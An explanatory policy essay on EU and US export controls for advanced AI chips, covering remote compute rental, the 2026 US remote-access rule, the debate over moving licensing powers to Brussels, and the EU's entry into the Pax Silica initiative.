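A company that cannot buy AI chips may still be able to rent them. For example, a Chinese developer can pay a data centre in Sweden for time on its H100s, send its data over the internet and receive a trained model. The chips stay in Sweden, so they are not exported, and the EU control list has no entry for computing time. Ordinary rental therefore does not need an EU licence, although an authority might be able to intervene if the provider also sent controlled technology abroad or gave technical help with a weapons programme.

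The United States has gone further. Its first broad attempt at controlling AI chips was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration published in January 2025. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with easier terms for close allies, including ten EU member states such as Germany, France and the Netherlands. The other seventeen, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, would have faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The standard limit was 790 million TPP per country up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

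The Commission objected at once. In a joint statement, Henna Virkkunen, its Executive Vice-President for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about the restrictions on some member states. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits. The rule would also have been awkward for the EU's single market, because a cloud company could have expanded freely in Germany but not in Poland.

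The rule's official text on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, delayed compliance so that companies could study and comment on the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally repeal it until 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

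This new rule no longer divides EU member states into tiers, but it still affects European data centres. A company now needs a US licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, "wherever located", if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country to which the United States restricts arms sales, such as China. The same applies if the companies using the computing power have an ultimate parent based in one of those places. The US government already required a licence for chips going to these companies, and the new rule extends that requirement to chips whose computing power they rent. Officials will decide applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

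If a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must get a licence. A data centre that was already serving such customers before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue, or it may face restrictions on future chip supplies. Companies and governments can comment on the rule until 18 January.

The ultimate-parent test could cause European providers more trouble than the headquarters test. Volvo Cars is based in Gothenburg, but the Chinese group Geely controls it. If Volvo rented enough computing power in Sweden to train driver-assistance software, the data centre might need US permission. Much will depend on what US officials count as a significant volume.

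Chip exporters must now also investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. They now need a US licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. They don't need this licence if the customer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. A Munich distributor selling H100 servers to a Malaysian data centre would therefore normally need licences from both BAFA and the US government, and US officials would also want to know who was going to rent the servers.

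The US Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on their chip supplies. An EU member state could therefore face penalties over what its data centres rent out, even though the Dual-Use Regulation gives its officials no general power to license such rentals.

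## Should more of the decision move from national capitals to Brussels?

The 500 series left licensing with national governments, and people who debate giving the EU a larger role often treat four separate proposals as one. The EU could add items to its common list without waiting for the international groups, press governments to consult each other before they adopt national lists, or agree a single position towards Washington. The Commission could also issue licences itself. Each proposal would need a different legal change, and a government can support one and oppose another.

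Much of the current debate goes back to the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls*, published in January 2024. It proposed steps on common listing, national lists and a common position, as well as an early review of the Dual-Use Regulation. It did not propose that the Commission take over licensing.

### Common listing without international consensus

The White Paper offered two ways to list items that Russia had blocked. Parliament and the Council could amend the list through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, or the Commission could adopt a delegated regulation once member states confirmed that they had made international commitments on the items. In May 2024, ministers called the legislative route unsuitable and asked the Commission to study the delegated regulation as a way of adding items "temporarily" (Council of the EU, *Council Conclusions on the White Paper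 on Export Controls*, 2024). The Commission used that route in 2025 and 2026, so common listing has gone ahead without changes to the Regulation's articles.

The White Paper also raised the more ambitious idea of a new legal provision for introducing common controls quickly when the international groups have not agreed. The ministers did not take this up in their conclusions. The provision could let a qualified majority decide, whereas the present method seems to need a commitment from every government. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Regulation to create it. The closest existing power covers only surveillance technology and depends on all member states acting together, and nobody had used it when the White Paper appeared.

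### Consulting before adopting a national list

A government can adopt a national control list without telling its neighbours first. The White Paper objects that the effects cross borders, and warns of the same kind of resale gap that the Dutch list may leave for used machines. If another country challenges a national list at the World Trade Organization, the Commission has to defend it, even if the government didn't consult the Commission beforehand.

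Copying another member state's list doesn't reliably close the gap. According to the White Paper, some member states have no legal basis for adopting a national list, and some cannot publish the controls they copy.

The Commission's answer was Recommendation (EU) 2025/683, released in April 2025. The Council of the EU's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on coordination of national control lists* (2025) sets out the procedure. A government planning a list should tell the others what risks it has identified and share a written draft. The other governments and the Commission can comment, and the government planning the list should consider their comments. Governments planning similar controls should try to adopt them at the same time.

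All of this is voluntary, and the phrase "on a voluntary basis" appears eight times in the annex's fifteen paragraphs. The White Paper had also suggested that the Commission might issue opinions on lists affecting the security of several member states, but the annex mentions only comments. The shared database now has a function for these exchanges, according to the European Commission's June 2026 report. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how much governments use that function.

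Making consultation compulsory would require amending Article 9. Ministers showed little support for that in 2024, when they insisted that national controls "remain a Member State competence" and that even voluntary coordination must leave governments free to act.

### A common position towards Washington

The White Paper proposed a forum in which senior officials from the Commission and the member states would work out common positions. Ministers politely declined, replying that the Council already had such a forum, its Working Party on Dual-Use Goods, and encouraging it to hold occasional high-level meetings. This kept the discussion in a body chaired by the national government that holds the Council's rotating presidency.

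Governments can agree on a political position without a new law, as several did when they backed the Dutch against the MATCH Act, but making that position binding on a Dutch licensing officer would require one. The EU also has no seat of its own in most of the groups that write the control lists. It is a member of the Australia Group and an observer in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but joining the Wassenaar Arrangement would require Russia's consent.

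The Commission has its own channel to Washington. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that an EU delegation was in the United States to settle the scope of a technology dialogue expected to cover advanced AI models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. The EU's stated condition was that its legislation was not up for negotiation.

### Did licensing move to Brussels in 2025?

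More of the decision should not move to Brussels, although two Dutch publications reported that something close to this had happened when the Commission adopted the first 500 series that September. Van Gerven (2025) wrote in *EU centralizes export controls, easing pressure on Dutch tech firms* that member states would still decide what went on the list but that the EU would handle licensing and enforcement. Holland High Tech also described the change as centralising enforcement in Brussels.

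The delegated regulation changed the list of controlled items but not the articles under which national authorities grant and refuse licences. It could not have changed those articles, because the Commission's delegated power extends only to the Regulation's annexes. Nine months later, the Commission still described licensing as the member states' work and noted that they issue global licences in different ways. Member states also handle enforcement. They reported 270 infringements in 2024, and their agencies imposed 144 penalties.

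Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, told the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that the Dutch government could now send anyone with a complaint about the list to Brussels. He was right about the list, but an American official who objects to a particular ASML licence still has to go to the Dutch government.

No formal proposal exists for the Commission to issue licences. Parliament and the Council would have to rewrite the Regulation's licensing articles, and the Commission would need many more staff. The EU used a halfway model when it controlled exports of Covid-19 vaccines in 2021. National authorities issued the licences, but had to follow the Commission's opinion if it disagreed with their draft decision.

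### What the Treaties allow

The EU Treaties give the EU exclusive power over trade policy towards the rest of the world, and the Dual-Use Regulation is based on that power. Under the same Treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Deciding whether AI chips can be exported to a Chinese laboratory plausibly involves both trade policy and national security.

In October 1995, the EU's Court of Justice addressed an earlier version of this problem in two German cases. In *Werner*, the authorities had refused a company a licence to send an industrial furnace to Libya. In *Leifer*, prosecutors had accused exporters of supplying Iraq with chemical plant and products without licences. The Court held that a rule restricting exports is trade policy even if its purpose is security, a point the European Commission cites in the White Paper. But it accepted that the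 export rules of the time allowed Germany to restrict exports on security grounds, so the power belonged to the EU, which had authorised member states to use it.

On that reading, national authorities license dual-use exports because the Regulation empowers them to, and Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council could change that. The ministers' statement that national controls "remain a Member State competence" describes current practice well but is hard to reconcile with the 1995 judgments.

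A government that opposed Commission licensing would probably rely on the national security clause, which entered the Treaty in its present form in 2009, after both cases. But in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about phone and internet records, the Court held that a member state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The EU would find it much harder to defend a decision forcing a government to allow an export that its own intelligence service considered dangerous. It could avoid most of that problem by letting the Commission block exports but not approve them over a national refusal.

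### Would central decisions be better ones?

The case for centralisation is strongest where national rules differ on the same item, because goods move freely inside the single market. Common listing already solves this for everything on the EU control list. Two authorities can still judge the same buyer differently, but the published figures cannot show how often that happens, so the size of the remaining problem is unknown. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, supported the White Paper's harmonisation efforts and asked member states and the Commission for a more coordinated approach, which is a much smaller change than having Brussels issue licences.

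Another argument for moving decisions to Brussels is that a member state acting alone is easier to pressure. The White Paper says that a member state with an important technology may face demands from allies to copy their controls, and threats of retaliation from the countries those controls target. Acting with the rest of the EU would give it the bargaining weight of the whole single market. The Dutch experience with ASML fits this description. But listing items at EU level moves only part of the pressure to Brussels, because the Dutch government still decides individual licences.

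Acting together would also spread the risk of Chinese retaliation to countries that have no chip industry to protect. Holland High Tech mentions observers who urge caution towards China because it restricts exports of critical minerals. But China might be more reluctant to punish 27 countries than one, since it would lose more trade. A country that stays out of the dispute isn't necessarily safe either, as the rare earth restrictions of 2025 showed.

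The practical objections to Commission licensing are harder to answer. The European Commission reports that in 2024 member states had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering the controls and issued 18,549 individual licences. The Commission's own export control staff are a team inside one directorate, so it would have to hire officials with the same skills or borrow them from member states. Information about a suspicious buyer often comes from national intelligence services, which may not want to share it with the Commission or with 26 other governments.

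Expertise varies between national licensing offices. Dutch officials have years of experience with lithography machines, while a small office may rarely receive an application for AI chips. A shared pool of technical advisers would help the small office without taking the decision away from it.

Central decisions could also be slower. The Dutch extension of September 2024 took effect a day after the minister announced it, while the first 500 series entered into force almost six months after the member states' commitment. The comparison is a little unfair to Brussels, because the Dutch had also spent months preparing their rules and the EU's rules covered 27 countries. Still, a government would probably want to keep the power to act alone in urgent cases.

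### Where governments and Parliament stand

The Dutch, German and French governments all belonged to the Council that adopted the 2024 conclusions, so each formally accepted common listing and defended national control, though their emphasis differs. The Dutch argue against the MATCH Act on the grounds that a country must set its own export controls, which would be awkward to combine with a call for Commission licensing. According to the White Paper, Laurence Boone, then France's Europe minister, said in March 2023 that the EU needed to complete its doctrine on which technologies it would export and to whom. France therefore already wanted a more developed European policy before the Commission proposed one, but it has been wary of American-led coordination.

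Parliament had wanted the present Regulation to give the EU a stronger role, and it let both 500-series updates take effect. Groothuis's enthusiasm for the first update is one member's view, and Parliament has not voted for Commission licensing.

### Pax Silica as a test of unity

In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for AI chips, critical minerals and related technology. The Commission wanted the EU to join as a bloc. On 27 March 2026, member states failed to agree, and seven had reservations, according to Paulic's *Pax Silica*. By mid-April, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Finland were calling for a prompt signature. France wanted to know how much influence the EU would really have.

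Export controls were central to the dispute over whether the EU should join Pax Silica, a US-led chip alliance. The main worry was that the EU might face new US controls on AI chips that would strain its single market, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU splits on US-led initiative* (2026). France portrayed the alliance as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to Bertuzzi's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026). Germany, Italy and the Netherlands argued that joining would let the EU present a united front to Washington. By then, Greece, Finland and Sweden had joined on their own.

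The Commission overcame the reservations by limiting what membership meant. It promised to consult the Council regularly and said that the declaration was not legally binding. It also said that joining would not affect export controls under the Dual-Use Regulation or the division of powers between the EU and its member states, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. National ambassadors approved the plan without discussion on 3 June (Agence Europe, *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative*, 2026). The Commission announced its signature on 25 June. The Netherlands joined separately, which did not commit it to any binding restrictions, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*.

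Disagreement returned in November, when the United States sought to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU countries complained of vague definitions, wording about superintelligence and risks to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The United States and nine partners then signed a declaration that set up five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital reported in *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). At least a dozen countries had joined the original initiative, so some of them did not sign.

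Member states can therefore reach a common position, but they reached this one almost ten weeks after the first failed attempt, and it did not change their powers over export controls. That agreement is weak evidence that they could agree on a harder question, such as whether ASML may service a particular machine in Shanghai.

### The evaluation that could reopen the Regulation

The next opportunity for reform is the Commission's evaluation of the whole Regulation. The White Paper had proposed it for early 2025, but ministers preferred to put existing rules into practice first, and the Commission launched it in June 2026. The evaluation covers how well the Regulation protects security and human rights, including through its rules on surveillance technology. It also covers whether the Regulation has avoided unnecessary burdens on trade, given exporters a level playing field and supported innovation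 and international research, according to Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*. Of these topics, the level playing field is the most likely to raise the division of power between Brussels and the capitals.

The general consultation ran from 23 July to 15 October, according to the European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*. A separate consultation for specialists closed on 11 September. The Commission will later interview some of the affected companies in depth, according to PwC Deutschland's *EU Commission* (2026). Broad participation would help, because the White Paper's consultation in 2024 drew only 23 replies.

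QuIC, a European quantum industry group, wants faster licensing and asks the EU to add South Korea to the general authorisation for friendly destinations, according to Ivezic's *Quantum Export Controls* (2026). Ivezic points out that QuIC's paper has no data on how long licences take. Without such data, it is hard to judge whether companies need a different authority or just more staff at the existing one.

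The Commission scheduled its annual public conference, the Export Control Forum, for 20 November, the day the 2026 list took effect. The European Commission's *Export Control Forum 2026* (2026) invited national experts, Parliament, industry, academics and civil society to discuss recent developments, but announced no proposal for reform. No published account of the discussion shows whether officials or companies called for one.

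The Regulation gives the Commission until September 2028 to complete the evaluation and report its main findings to Parliament, the Council and the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body. Any change to the licensing articles would then need a legislative proposal and the agreement of Parliament and the Council. The last overhaul took almost five years, from the Commission's proposal in September 2016 to the law's adoption in May 2021.
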